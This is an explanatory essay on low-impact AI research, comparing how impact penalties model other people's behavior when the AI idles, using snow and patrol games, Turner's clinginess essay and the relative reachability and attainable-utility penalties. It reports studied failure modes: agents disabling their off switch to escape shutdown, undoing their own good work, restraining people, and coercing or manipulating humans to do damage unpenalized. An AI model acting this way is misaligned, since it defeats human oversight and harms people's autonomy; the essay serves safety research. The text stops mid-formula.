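# What other people do when an AI does nothing: fixed and re-optimized behavior in AI impact counterfactuals

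## The idle counterfactual and the three ways to treat other people in it

Low-impact AI is a branch of AI safety research on building systems that finish a task while changing little else in the world. Designers usually train such a system to maximize a reward, a number that rises as the system gets closer to completing its task. But a reward for carrying a box across a room doesn't account for a vase in the way, and nobody can list in advance everything a system might damage. Researchers have therefore looked for one general term in the reward that discourages damage of any kind.

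The usual candidate is an impact penalty. Designers subtract it from the reward in proportion to how far the system's behavior moves the world away from some reference state, the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the whole objective as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the ordinary goal (filtering spam, say), $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ sets how heavily impact counts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave a version for reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the system receives

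$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation between the two, and $\beta$ scales the penalty. Some tasks require breakage, so $\beta$ should be small enough that the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but large enough that the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

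Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat the baseline, the deviation measure and the scale as three separate design decisions, and note that most published proposals fit this form. Deciding how to treat other people is part of choosing the baseline.

### Why the baseline is usually an idle AI

The simplest baseline is the world as it stood when the AI started work. It fails because the world also changes in ways the AI doesn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touched the dish. With the starting state as the baseline and either of two deviation measures, it took the dish off the belt, because a customer eating sushi is an irreversible change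 from the starting state. When the researchers used a baseline in which the agent does nothing, it stopped interfering, because the customer eats in that world too and his meal no longer counts as impact.

The main reason for measuring impact against inaction is that any measure of impact needs a "default world" for comparison, and an idle AI supplies one. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) bases this need on the intuition that a low-impact action makes little difference compared with what would have happened otherwise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive "null" policy, such as one where a robot just stands in place. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes side-effect methods as penalizing deviations from a baseline, often one in which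 the agent takes no action.

Researchers have defined the idle counterfactual, the imagined world in which the AI does nothing, in several ways. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To make this possible in principle, they imagine that the start signal runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Krakovna and colleagues instead leave the agent in place and have it take a "noop", an action with the same effect as being off for one time step. The two versions are similar but not identical because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an AI's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, someone who owns a snow-clearing robot may never buy good boots, whether or not the robot moves on a given morning.

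Designers also have to choose when the idling begins. If the AI in the counterfactual idles from the start, the real AI has a reason to undo its own good work. In another of the simulations, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that was carrying it to destruction. The vase breaks in the idle world, so under several of the penalties the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli avoid this in *Conservative Agency* (2019) with a stepwise baseline, which makes a new comparison between acting and not acting at each time step. They intend it partly to allow for the responses of humans in the environment.

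Idling is not always harmless either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not really being passive. Similarly, a car whose driver does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if this crash is the baseline, an AI driver gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee spills in the baseline too.

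All of these versions leave open what people do in the idle world. Armstrong and Levinstein saw part of the problem, observing in a footnote that if the AI failed to turn on, its designers would probably question their probability estimates and try again. A commenter on Turner's earlier essay *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* (2018) similarly complained that people usually imagine "what would happen if the agent did nothing and then people shrugged", when a more plausible outcome is that people decide the design doesn't work and build a different one.

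### Actions, policies and equilibria

Stating the options precisely takes some vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of agents whose results depend on one another's choices.

An *action* is what an agent does on one occasion, such as a commuter taking her umbrella this morning. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent may observe, such as taking the umbrella whenever rain is forecast. Someone who watches the commuter for a week with no rain in the forecast won't learn what she does when rain is forecast.

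A *best response* is the policy that serves an agent best given the policies of all the others. If a man's friends always meet at the café at noon and he wants to see them, his best response is to go at noon. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent gains by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Drivers are in a Nash equilibrium when they all keep to the right, because a driver who switched to the left alone would cause an accident.

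A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium whose policies remain best responses after every possible history, including histories that never occur in equilibrium. The standard example of a Nash equilibrium that fails this test involves an empty threat. A father says he will cancel the family holiday if his daughter misbehaves, and she behaves, so he never has to carry out the threat. But if she did misbehave, he would rather go on holiday than cancel it.

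*Stackelberg reasoning*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, adds an order of moves. A leader commits to a policy, the followers learn it, and then they choose their best responses. For example, a shop posts its opening hours, and customers plan their errands around them.

### The snow game

Snow has fallen overnight on the path outside a resident's door. A robot clears the path before he gets up, and he goes out for his usual walk and loses 0. If the snow were still there, he could walk through it and lose 10, stay home and lose 6, or shovel the path before setting out and lose 3.

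We can measure the robot's impact as the difference between what the resident loses in the real world and what he would lose if the robot idled. The real loss is 0, so the impact depends on what he does in the idle world, which we can specify in three ways.

Under *replayed actions*, other people do in the idle world exactly what they did in the real one. The resident went for a walk in the real world, so he walks into the snow in the idle one and loses 10. Under *fixed policies*, people keep their rules but may act differently because they observe something different. The resident's rule is to walk when the path is clear and stay home when snow blocks it. In the idle world he sees snow, so he stays home and loses 6. Under *re-optimized policies*, people choose the rules that suit them best given that the AI idles. The resident now chooses to shovel the snow and loses 3.

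The robot did the same work in every case, yet its measured impact is 10, 6 or 3.

Turner's essay has a notation that separates the first two readings. He writes $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ for everything that follows, immediately or later, when a human follows policy $\pi_H$ and a machine follows policy $\pi_M$. Under fixed policies, the machine does nothing and the human still follows $\pi_H$. Under replayed actions, the machine does nothing but the human acts as if he had watched it carry out $\pi_M$. The human doesn't choose a new policy in either case.

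The resident's habit of staying home can persist even though shoveling an uncleared path would halve his loss. While the robot clears the path every time, he never uses the part of his rule that covers snow, so a poor rule doesn't reduce his reward. His habit is therefore a best response to a robot that always clears. If the robot earns its reward by clearing, it has no reason to change either, and the pair are in a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium isn't subgame-perfect, because on a morning when the robot failed to come, the resident would do better to shovel. A resident whose rule already included shoveling would lose 3 under both fixed and re-optimized policies, so the gap between 6 and 3 comes entirely from a part of the resident's rule that he has never had to use.

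### The patrol game

A second robot patrols a street at night. A burglar stays away, and the residents lose 0. If he broke in, they would lose 10.

Suppose the robot idles for one night. Under replayed actions, the burglar stays away because he did so in the real world. Under fixed policies, he also stays away, because his rule is to avoid any street that was patrolled last week, and idling tonight doesn't change last week's patrols. The residents lose 0 in both cases, so the patrol has no impact under either treatment. Under re-optimized policies, the burglar knows the robot is idle and chooses the policy that is best for him, which is to break in, and the residents lose 10.

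This last case is Stackelberg reasoning with an idle robot as the leader. The burglar has to learn that the robot is idle before he settles on a plan, whereas the resident only has to look out of his window. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond et al., 2023) distinguishes changes made before agents choose their policies from changes made after, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the idea to cases where each agent decides based on the changes it can see. The burglar's belief about how often the robot patrols matters just as much, since that belief keeps him off the street more than the robot itself does.

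Both robots leave residents with a loss of 0 in the real world, so each measured impact equals the loss in the idle world:

| Assumption about others in the idle world | What the resident does | Measured impact of the snow robot | What the burglar does | Measured impact of the patrol robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed actions | Walks through the snow | 10 | Stays away | 0 |
| Fixed policies | Stays home | 6 | Stays away | 0 |
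| Re-optimized policies | Shovels | 3 | Breaks in | 10 |

Under the first two assumptions, only the snow robot has an impact. Under the third, the patrol robot's impact is more than three times the snow robot's.

The reversal happens because the resident in the snow game bears the loss that the measure tracks, while the burglar gains from the residents' losses. When the resident picks his best option, the idle world gets better for him and the robot's contribution looks smaller. When the burglar picks his best option, the idle world gets worse for the residents and the robot's contribution looks larger. Whether re-optimization raises or lowers measured impact therefore depends on whose choices adapt and whose losses count.

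These differences are big enough to change what the robots do. Suppose each robot gets a task reward of 5 for doing its job and 0 for idling, and the scale $\beta$ is 1. With replayed actions, the snow robot would net 5 − 10 = −5 by clearing the path, so it leaves the snow, while the patrol robot nets 5 and goes out. Fixed policies lead to the same decisions, though the snow robot would net −1 by clearing the path. With re-optimized policies, the snow robot nets 2 and clears the path, while the patrol robot would net −5 by going out, so it stays in.

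### Absolute change and losses only

In both games, impact means the absolute change in residents' loss, so the robots' help counts as impact too. Designers add an impact penalty because the reward may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed, and a penalty that ignores improvements may not deter harmful behavior. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that predicts its operators will shut it down if it does nothing. Escaping shutdown leaves the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty only on decreases in that ability would not discourage the escape. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with a baseline in which the agent idles from the start. Agents penalized only for decreases disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for changes in both directions left it alone. However, a penalty on all change also discourages changes that people want.

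Published penalties differ on this point. They also use measures other than residents' losses, such as how many states of the world the agent could still reach. The main measure from Krakovna and colleagues counts only reductions, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines a stepwise idle baseline with a penalty for negative effects alone. The penalty in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a study of language-model agents that do each other favors, was narrower still and applied only to favors that harmed an absent team. It cut the rate of harm among risky favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the agents also granted fewer favors overall, 70.5% compared with 77.5%.

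With a losses-only penalty, every impact in the table would be 0, since neither robot leaves the residents worse off than they would be in the idle world. The assumption about other people can still affect the penalty. Suppose the snow robot clears the path but breaks the resident's gate, which is a loss of 5 for him. If he would have lost 10 or 6 in the idle world, he is still better off, and the penalty is 0. If he would have shoveled and lost 3, he is worse off by 2, and the robot is penalized.

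## The case for holding other people's choices fixed: Turner's responsibility argument

Suppose the snow robot never touches the resident's gate, but the resident slams it on his way out for a walk and breaks it. Under fixed policies, he would have stayed home in the idle world and the gate would have survived, so the broken gate adds to the robot's impact. Under replayed actions, he goes out and slams the gate in the idle world too, so the broken gate adds nothing to the robot's impact.

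Alex Turner argues for the second result in his 2018 essay on clinginess. The resident chose to slam the gate, so he is responsible for that. If an AI is penalized for choices like this, it also has a reason to stop people from making them.

### Clingy agents

Turner ran into the problem in whitelisting, an impact penalty he had designed. The AI's designer shows it examples of acceptable changes to objects, and the penalty applies to every other change, such as a vase turning into shards. Turner tested whitelisting in 100 small, randomly generated grid worlds. At reasonable levels of noise in the agent's perception, the whitelisting agent finished every level without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

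Those worlds contained objects but no people. Where there are people, a penalty on broken vases applies no matter who breaks them, so the AI does better if it keeps everyone away from the vases. Turner calls an agent *clingy* if it stops other people, as well as itself, from having certain effects. One commenter considered this the most damning fault of whitelisting, because a safeguard shouldn't turn an AI that was already safe into a dangerous one.

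With an idle baseline, the AI's impact penalty excludes what people would have done anyway but includes what they do in response to the AI. Turner's example is an AI that cures people who would die if it idled. The survivors go on to break things, and none of that breakage happens in the idle world, so it counts toward the AI's penalty. The AI's best plan may then be to cure the patients and keep them in stasis.

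Turner uses the example of a forest fire to argue that an AI can be responsible for what its patients do later. A man might light the fire himself, persuade someone else to light it, unintentionally incite someone to light it, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. In each case, the fire happens if he acts and not otherwise. Turner suspects that people excuse the remote cases because nobody can predict them. In his essay, he assumes an AI that perfectly predicts other agents and the consequences of its actions, so that excuse doesn't apply to it.

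Turner therefore separates the AI's effects from other people's in another way, by modeling people as agents who make choices, whereas whitelisting had treated them like any other object. He had already complained that the inaction baseline overlooks people's wish to be free to respond to the AI, not just to act as they would have without it. His approach requires the AI to identify every relevant agent in its environment. He concedes that this looks hard to do robustly but says he sees no way around it.

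### When nobody has time to react

The essay has two players, Hugh Mann ($H$) and a machine, Ma Sheen ($M$). Hugh can represent everyone other than the machine. Turner writes $\pi_M^{:t}$ for a machine that follows its policy for the first $t$ time steps and then does nothing, so $\pi_M^{:0}$ is a machine that does nothing throughout.

In the one-off setting, each player makes a single choice. Turner's cartoon shows a control panel with two buttons, one that razes a city for a gain of 0.001 utility and one marked "Don't". The machine should pay for

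$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M^{:0}),$$

that is, for every effect that occurs when it acts and does not occur when it idles. Razing the city adds a great many effects, and the machine pays for all of them, including the delayed ones.

Hugh keeps his policy in the idle world. He also takes the same action, because he chooses only once and cannot see and respond to what the machine did. Fixed policies and replayed actions therefore give the same answer here, and Turner does not object to the formula.

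### When people can react

In the second setting, which Turner calls stationary iterative, both players act repeatedly, and each sees what the other did on earlier turns. Turner restricts this setting so that earlier actions never change which actions are available later or what those actions do.

Turner calls the first formula naive in this setting. Suppose Hugh sees the machine press a button and responds by pressing his own, which floods a basement. If the machine had done nothing, Hugh's policy would have led him not to press his button. The flood happens only if the machine acts, so the formula penalizes the machine for it. In Turner's words, the scheme "doesn't account for H's right to change its mind in response to M".

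He replaces Hugh's policy in the idle world with $\pi_H|\pi_M$, the actions Hugh would select if he observed the machine carrying out its policy. The machine now pays for

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M, \pi_M^{:0}).$$

This is the replayed-actions assumption. Hugh presses his button in both worlds, so the flood cancels out of the comparison and only the effects of the machine's own button remain. The machine no longer gains anything by keeping Hugh away from the panel.

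The restriction on earlier actions guarantees that Hugh's replayed button press does in the idle world what it did in the real one. The snow game breaks this restriction because clearing the path changes how a walk turns out for the resident. Replaying his walk therefore produces a loss of 10, which he would never have knowingly accepted.

### The vase

Turner's own counterexample has the same structure. A vase stands between Hugh and the machine. The machine pushes it to the left, within Hugh's reach, and Hugh decides to break it. He could not have broken it if the machine hadn't pushed it.

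If we replay Hugh's actions in the idle world, he swings at the spot where the vase would have been and hits nothing, so the vase survives. The vase breaks only in the real world, so the machine is penalized for Hugh's decision to break it, the kind of penalty that replaying actions was supposed to prevent.

In the third setting, called iterative and meant to be realistic, Turner tests the plan one step at a time instead of comparing the whole plan with total idleness. For each step $t$, the machine simulates following its plan for $t$ steps and then idling ($\pi_M^{:t}$), and following it for $t-1$ steps and then idling ($\pi_M^{:t-1}$). He attributes to step $t$ any effects that appear only in the first simulation. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, not with the number of people involved.

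Suppose the machine pushes the vase at step 1 and Hugh breaks it at step 2. The test of step 1 compares worlds with and without the push, and the difference at that moment is the vase's position. The test of step 2 compares two worlds in which the machine has already pushed the vase. Hugh has seen the push and breaks the vase in both, so the breakage is not a difference between them.

So in each comparison, Hugh has now lived with the real AI up to the step being tested, and the AI goes idle only then instead of from the start. Both histories include his earlier reactions.

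Turner then found a flaw in this version. If the machine pushes a vase off a table at step 1 and catches it at step 2, the test of step 1 stops the plan before the catch, so the vase breaks in the simulation. The test then penalizes the machine for damage that never happens. Turner therefore added a condition that an effect counts only if it also occurs, at the same time step, when the machine carries out its full plan.

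Under the amendment, an AI gets no penalty for dropping a vase and then catching it, which Turner later saw as a fault. His subsequent list of requirements for impact measures includes penalizing plans that would have a high impact if someone disabled the AI halfway through, and he asked whether juggling bombs should count as low-impact just because the juggler is good. He no longer endorses grading impact measures by that list, but the objection applies to his own amendment.

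### The belt and the person

Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the relative reachability paper, liked the step-by-step comparison because it doesn't penalize the AI repeatedly for the same action, which reduces the AI's incentive to undo its own good work. But she pointed out in the comments that it seemed to miss delayed effects. If the AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the belt breaks it several steps later, the vase is already on the belt in both simulations when it breaks, so the AI isn't penalized for the breakage. An AI could exploit this by acting through chains of events that take a while to unfold.

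Turner replied that the point was correct for the essay as written, but that he had left out his intention for both simulations to continue indefinitely after step $t$. The test of the step in which the AI puts the vase on the belt then includes the later breakage, and the AI is penalized for it once.

Taken literally, though, this repair seems to bring back the penalty for Hugh's vase. If the simulations for step 1 run on, the longer one includes the push and then Hugh breaking the vase, while the shorter one includes neither. Hugh also breaks the vase under the full plan, so the breakage meets every condition for a penalty. The AI is penalized for neither the belt nor Hugh if the simulations stop at the step being tested, and for both if they run on. To penalize the AI for the belt but not for Hugh, a measure has to distinguish Hugh, who makes choices, from the belt, which doesn't.

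This distinction depends on the assumption that the AI can identify all the agents. Krakovna's first suggestion was to drop the distinction and replace $\pi_H$ with a policy for the whole environment, since processes other than people can also react to an AI. That would simplify the modeling but leave no way to tell Hugh from the belt.

### Restricting people or working through them

Turner thought his final formulation solved clinginess, because the machine is penalized for its own effects and not for Hugh's. He also thought it had a serious flaw. If Hugh's actions aren't penalized, the machine can avoid the penalty by getting Hugh to do the damage. It could threaten him, or coerce him more directly if nothing separates its actions from the workings of his mind.

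For example, suppose moving a vase out of the way earns the AI a reward of 5, a broken vase counts as an impact of 10, and Hugh will break the vase if the AI moves it within his reach. If the AI is penalized for Hugh's reactions, moving the vase nets 5 − 10 = −5, so the AI leaves it where it is. But if locking Hugh out of the room has a measured impact of 1, locking him out and moving the vase nets 5 − 1 = 4, so the AI does both.

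Now suppose the AI gets its reward of 5 only if the vase is destroyed, and it isn't penalized for Hugh's actions. The AI nets −5 if it smashes the vase itself and 5 if it threatens Hugh until he does.

Turner concluded that impact measures lie on a continuum. At one end, the AI takes responsibility for every side effect and has an incentive to take away other agents' autonomy. At the other end, it takes no responsibility for what people do, which is safe only if people are incorruptible. He doubted that a penalty on eliminating people would help much, since other forms of coercion would remain. The measure needs to distinguish a person the AI forces at gunpoint to break a vase from a person who sees the AI do something and decides to break one, and he knew of no way to do this without value judgments.

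Replayed actions still have some use despite this argument. Turner thought that an AI whose goals were already good would stay good under his scheme and would have no new reason to restrain anyone. He worries about an AI with bad goals, which is the kind an impact penalty exists to contain. If such an AI can talk people into doing things, it can get around the penalty.

### Krakovna's doubt

Krakovna agreed that an AI that could use human actions without penalty would have an incentive to manipulate people, and thought this potentially very bad. She was less sure that an AI penalized for human reactions would put people in stasis. Stasis is itself a large effect, so the AI might instead avoid influencing people unduly, which would be a good outcome.

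In the example above, the AI locks the door because locking Hugh out counts as an impact of only 1. If it counted as 5 or more, the AI would gain nothing by locking the door and would leave the vase alone. So Krakovna is right if the measure counts restraining someone as a big change to the world. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the AI a strong incentive to offset its own work.

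Her argument also depends on what the people would be doing in the idle world. Locking up someone who would otherwise be at work moves the world a long way from the baseline. But the patients in Turner's example are dead in the idle world. A cured patient in stasis is closer to that baseline than one who goes home and lives for forty years, so penalizing large effects doesn't protect him from stasis.

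An AI could also prevent reactions more quietly, by withholding information. A commenter imagined an AI that finds a cure for cancer and keeps it secret, because telling people would lead them to cure one another. Turner agreed that a penalty on human reactions might have this result. People who don't know about the cure behave almost exactly as they would have if the AI had done nothing, so a measure that heavily penalizes stasis could still penalize secrecy very little.

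Krakovna proposed a different trade-off. A step-by-step comparison discourages offsetting but allows manipulation, while a comparison with an AI that idles from the start discourages manipulation but can encourage offsetting. She wondered whether some combination of the two could avoid both problems.

Turner suggested penalizing the AI at every time step for the distance between the changes it observes and the changes expected in the idle world. He thought this might prevent both manipulation and stasis, but he saw that it would lock the world into one particular history. Krakovna expected it to keep the AI from finding useful solutions that nobody had foreseen. The penalty would also bring back offsetting. If the AI deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, everything people do afterwards departs from the idle world, and the AI has an incentive to reverse those departures. People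 might also replace an idle AI with another design, which is a further problem for any comparison with idling from the start.

In a later exchange with Turner about simulations that continue after each step, a defender of the step-by-step comparison accepted that the AI would prefer actions that lead people to change their behavior less in response, and thought this desirable. Once the AI has acted, people's reactions are part of the baseline, so it gains nothing by suppressing them afterwards. Turner agreed that a reasonable person with this preference would behave well, but he feared that an AI would restrict people's reactions in advance as much as it could.

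### The Shapley value

Before writing the essay, Turner saw three possibilities. Clever counterfactuals might isolate an agent's effects, responsibility might be too entangled with ethics to have a compact solution, or there might be some other solution he hadn't found. He gave little weight to the second. By the end, he was slightly more pessimistic and thought it less likely that a concise solution could avoid difficult value judgments. He guessed that a better formulation, if one existed, would either give the players different information in the counterfactual at each time step or use something like the Shapley value.

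In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value divides a joint result among the players. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could join. In the vase example, neither the machine's push nor Hugh's swing breaks the vase alone, so whoever joins second adds the breakage. Each joins second in half of the orders, so each is responsible for half of the breakage.

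This is an attractive way to handle shared responsibility, but Turner didn't work it out, and it's unclear whether it avoids his trade-off. An AI penalized for half of what Hugh does still has an incentive to restrain him, and it still avoids half the penalty by acting through him. The calculation also depends on what would happen without the AI. In the snow game, that means deciding whether the resident alone would lose 10, 6 or 3, which is the original problem.

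### Direct and total effects

Statisticians face a similar choice when they study *mediation*, in which a cause works partly by changing something else that then changes the outcome. In an example from University of Edinburgh teaching material, an applicant's gender may affect hiring directly, through an employer's prejudice, or indirectly, through education and qualifications. Which effect is larger matters for policy, because prejudice and unequal schooling call for different remedies.

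The *total effect* of a cause is the whole difference it makes, including the part that passes through an intermediate step, called a mediator. A *direct effect* leaves out the part that passes through the mediator. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) traces the best-known modern definitions, those of natural direct and indirect effects, to Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001).

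In an impact penalty, the AI's behavior is the cause, other people's behavior is the mediator, and the state of the world is the outcome. Fixed policies measure the total effect, since people respond to the idle AI as their rules dictate. Replayed actions measure a direct effect, since people behave as if the AI had acted. Write $L$ for the resident's loss, given what the robot does and what he does. In the snow game, the two measures are

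$$\text{direct: } L(\text{idle}, \text{walk}) - L(\text{clear}, \text{walk}) = 10 - 0 = 10,$$

$$\text{total: } L(\text{idle}, \text{home}) - L(\text{clear}, \text{walk}) = 6 - 0 = 6.$$

The difference of −4 is the indirect effect. When the resident sees snow and stays home, he saves himself 4 of the 10 he would have lost by walking. The direct effect is larger than the total effect here because his response reduces the harm. In the gate example, the direct effect is zero and the total effect comes entirely through the resident, which is why Turner would excuse the robot. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) applies the same idea to settings with several decision-makers, defining an agent-specific effect as the part of an action's effect that propagates through other agents.

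Mediation analysis also explains why Turner's second formula gives the wrong result for the vase. Measuring a direct effect requires choosing where to hold the mediator, which here is Hugh's behavior. Turner's second formula holds Hugh to what he does when the machine acts, so he swings in both worlds, and the vase breaks only in the world where the machine pushed it. The usual natural direct effect holds him to what he would do if the machine did not act. Hugh then leaves the vase alone in both worlds, even after the push, so the direct effect on the vase is zero, as Turner wanted.

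The same choice has the odd result in the snow game that the robot has no impact if the resident, who stays home in both worlds, loses 6 by doing so whether or not the path is clear. The two direct effects differ whenever the result of a person's action depends on what the AI did, as it does with both the vase and the snow.

Direct effects are also hard to test, because they combine a person's response to one situation with the facts of another, and nobody can observe that combination just by switching the AI on or off. Some statisticians therefore define direct effects by splitting the cause into parts that an experimenter could set separately. For the snow robot, the parts would be clearing the path and showing the resident a clear path, and an experimenter could test the replayed-actions world by leaving the snow and hiding it from him. Testing fixed policies is much easier, because the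 experimenter only has to switch off the robot for one morning and watch what the resident does.

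## Standard penalties treat other people as part of the environment

An AI with an impact penalty has to compare acting with idling before every action. It can't switch itself off each time to see what people would do without it, so it relies on predictions from a model of its environment. In the two best-known penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, that model doesn't represent people separately. Their behavior is part of how the environment changes, and it follows the same rule whether the AI acts or idles. Both penalties therefore implicitly assume that people's policies are fixed.

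### The two formulas

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures how far an AI has reduced its own ability to reach other states of the world. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the AI needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$, which is at most 1, discounts states that take longer to reach. The penalty averages the loss of reachability over the whole set of states $\mathcal{S}$:

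$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

In the stepwise version, the baseline $s'_t$ is the state the AI would now be in if it had idled instead of taking its last action. Some damage takes time to appear, so the researchers continue both branches with the AI idle and replace each $R$ with its discounted average along that branch.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$, which need not have anything to do with the AI's task. For each one, the AI learns a value $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the total reward it could collect by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for idling, the penalty and the AI's full reward are

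$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

$\text{SCALE}$ stops the size of the auxiliary rewards from mattering, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each built to provoke a particular fault. It passed all five, while relative reachability with a baseline of idling from the start failed two. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects. But the people in these worlds have only one thing to do. One paces back and forth, and another stands where a pallet is about to arrive. Similarly, the customer in Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant eats whatever reaches him. All of them behave the same way under replayed actions, fixed policies and re-optimized policies, so these experiments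 can't show which assumption a penalty should make.

The method is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a fixed baseline action but allows scores other than $Q$-values. To guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, it also adjusts $\lambda$ as the system runs. Adjusting $\lambda$ changes how much the penalty counts, but not the prediction of what people do when the AI does nothing.

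### The human policy inside the transition rule

Both penalties describe the environment with a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows if the AI takes action $a$ in state $s$. If there is a person in the environment, the next state also depends on what that person does. Write $a_H$ for the person's action, $\pi_H(a_H|s)$ for the probability that they take it in state $s$, and $T(s'|s,a,a_H)$ for the probability of $s'$ given both actions. Then

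$$P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H|s)\,T(s'|s,a,a_H).$$

The AI's action appears only in $T$. When the AI computes the idle branch, it replaces $a$ with $\varnothing$ and leaves $\pi_H$ unchanged. This step isn't visible in the notation because $P$ already averages over the person's actions. Lindner and colleagues use similar notation in their survey, where the idle baseline is a distribution over states that depends on a starting state and the AI's inaction policy, with no term for anyone else's policy.

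The person can still react. If the robot idles, the next state has snow in it, and the resident acts on $\pi_H(\cdot|\text{snow})$ instead of $\pi_H(\cdot|\text{clear})$. This rule differs from the replayed-actions assumption, which Turner defended in his 2018 essay on clinginess, a year before he and his colleagues published their penalty. People can also respond to the past if the state records it. For the burglar to avoid streets that the robot patrolled last week, the state has to include last week's patrols.

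If people re-optimized their behavior, $\pi_H$ would depend on the AI's policy as well as on the state. The idle branch would then need its own human policy, and therefore its own transition rule, so the AI could no longer learn a single $P$ for both branches.

To run the snow game through attainable utility preservation, let the only auxiliary reward be the resident's loss with a minus sign, and leave out the scaling. The robot has one chance to clear the path before the resident gets up. If it clears, he walks and loses nothing, so $Q(\text{clear})=0$. If it idles, he follows his rule and stays home:

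$$Q(\varnothing)=\sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H|\text{snow})\cdot\big(-L(\text{idle},a_H)\big)=-6.$$

If the resident keeps following his rule, the penalty is $|0-(-6)|=6$. If he instead takes his best action, then $Q(\varnothing)=\max(-10,-6,-3)=-3$ and the penalty is 3.

### Only the AI chooses again

Attainable utility preservation does re-optimize one policy, the AI's own. After the first step, $Q_{R_i}$ assumes that the AI does whatever is best for $R_i$:

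$$Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)=R_i(s,\varnothing)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,\varnothing)\,\max_{a'}Q_{R_i}(s',a').$$

The maximum is over the AI's actions, while the person's actions are part of $P$. In the idle branch, the AI therefore does nothing for one step and then pursues only the auxiliary goal, while everyone else follows the behavior fixed in $P$ and does not re-optimize.

Suppose the snow robot could clear the path at five or at six in the morning. At five, idling seems to do the resident no harm, because its $Q$-value assumes that the robot will then act for his welfare and clear the path at six. The penalty for clearing at five is therefore 0 instead of 6, if we ignore discounting. Turner and colleagues found the same fault in their off-switch world. They calculated that an agent that disables its off switch gets a penalty of 1, while a comparison with being shut down would give $1/(1-\gamma)$,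 which is 250 at their default setting of $\gamma=0.996$. They fixed this by having the AI predict the results of idling for several steps before it compares $Q$-values. In the snow game, if the robot idles in the comparison until the resident gets up, the penalty is 6 again. The correction makes the AI's own behavior in the idle branch more realistic but doesn't change the resident's rule.

Whether a penalty needs a better model of other people depends partly on the penalty's purpose. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), wrote in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the baseline should show what happens by default. In the comments, Koen Holtman argued that seeking power becomes catastrophic mainly when agents with different goals interact, so he wanted models with at least two players. Turner replied that the minimal design only has to keep the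 AI from gaining much power for itself, and that this shouldn't require accounting for other agents' power.

Turner's reply explains why a penalty might not measure what happens to other people, but it doesn't remove the assumption about how they behave. How much an AI can attain depends on who would stop it, which $\pi_H$ also determines. In the off-switch world, the penalty works because the model includes someone who will shut the AI down.

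### Considerate reinforcement learning

Other researchers include people in the AI's objective explicitly. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add the expected rewards of others to the AI's own reward, with a "caring coefficient" $\alpha_i$ for each agent $i$. In the version where everyone acts at the same time, the AI (agent 1) receives

$$r(s,a,s')=\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\sum_{i}\alpha_i\sum_j \Pr(r^{(i)}_j)\,r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s'),$$

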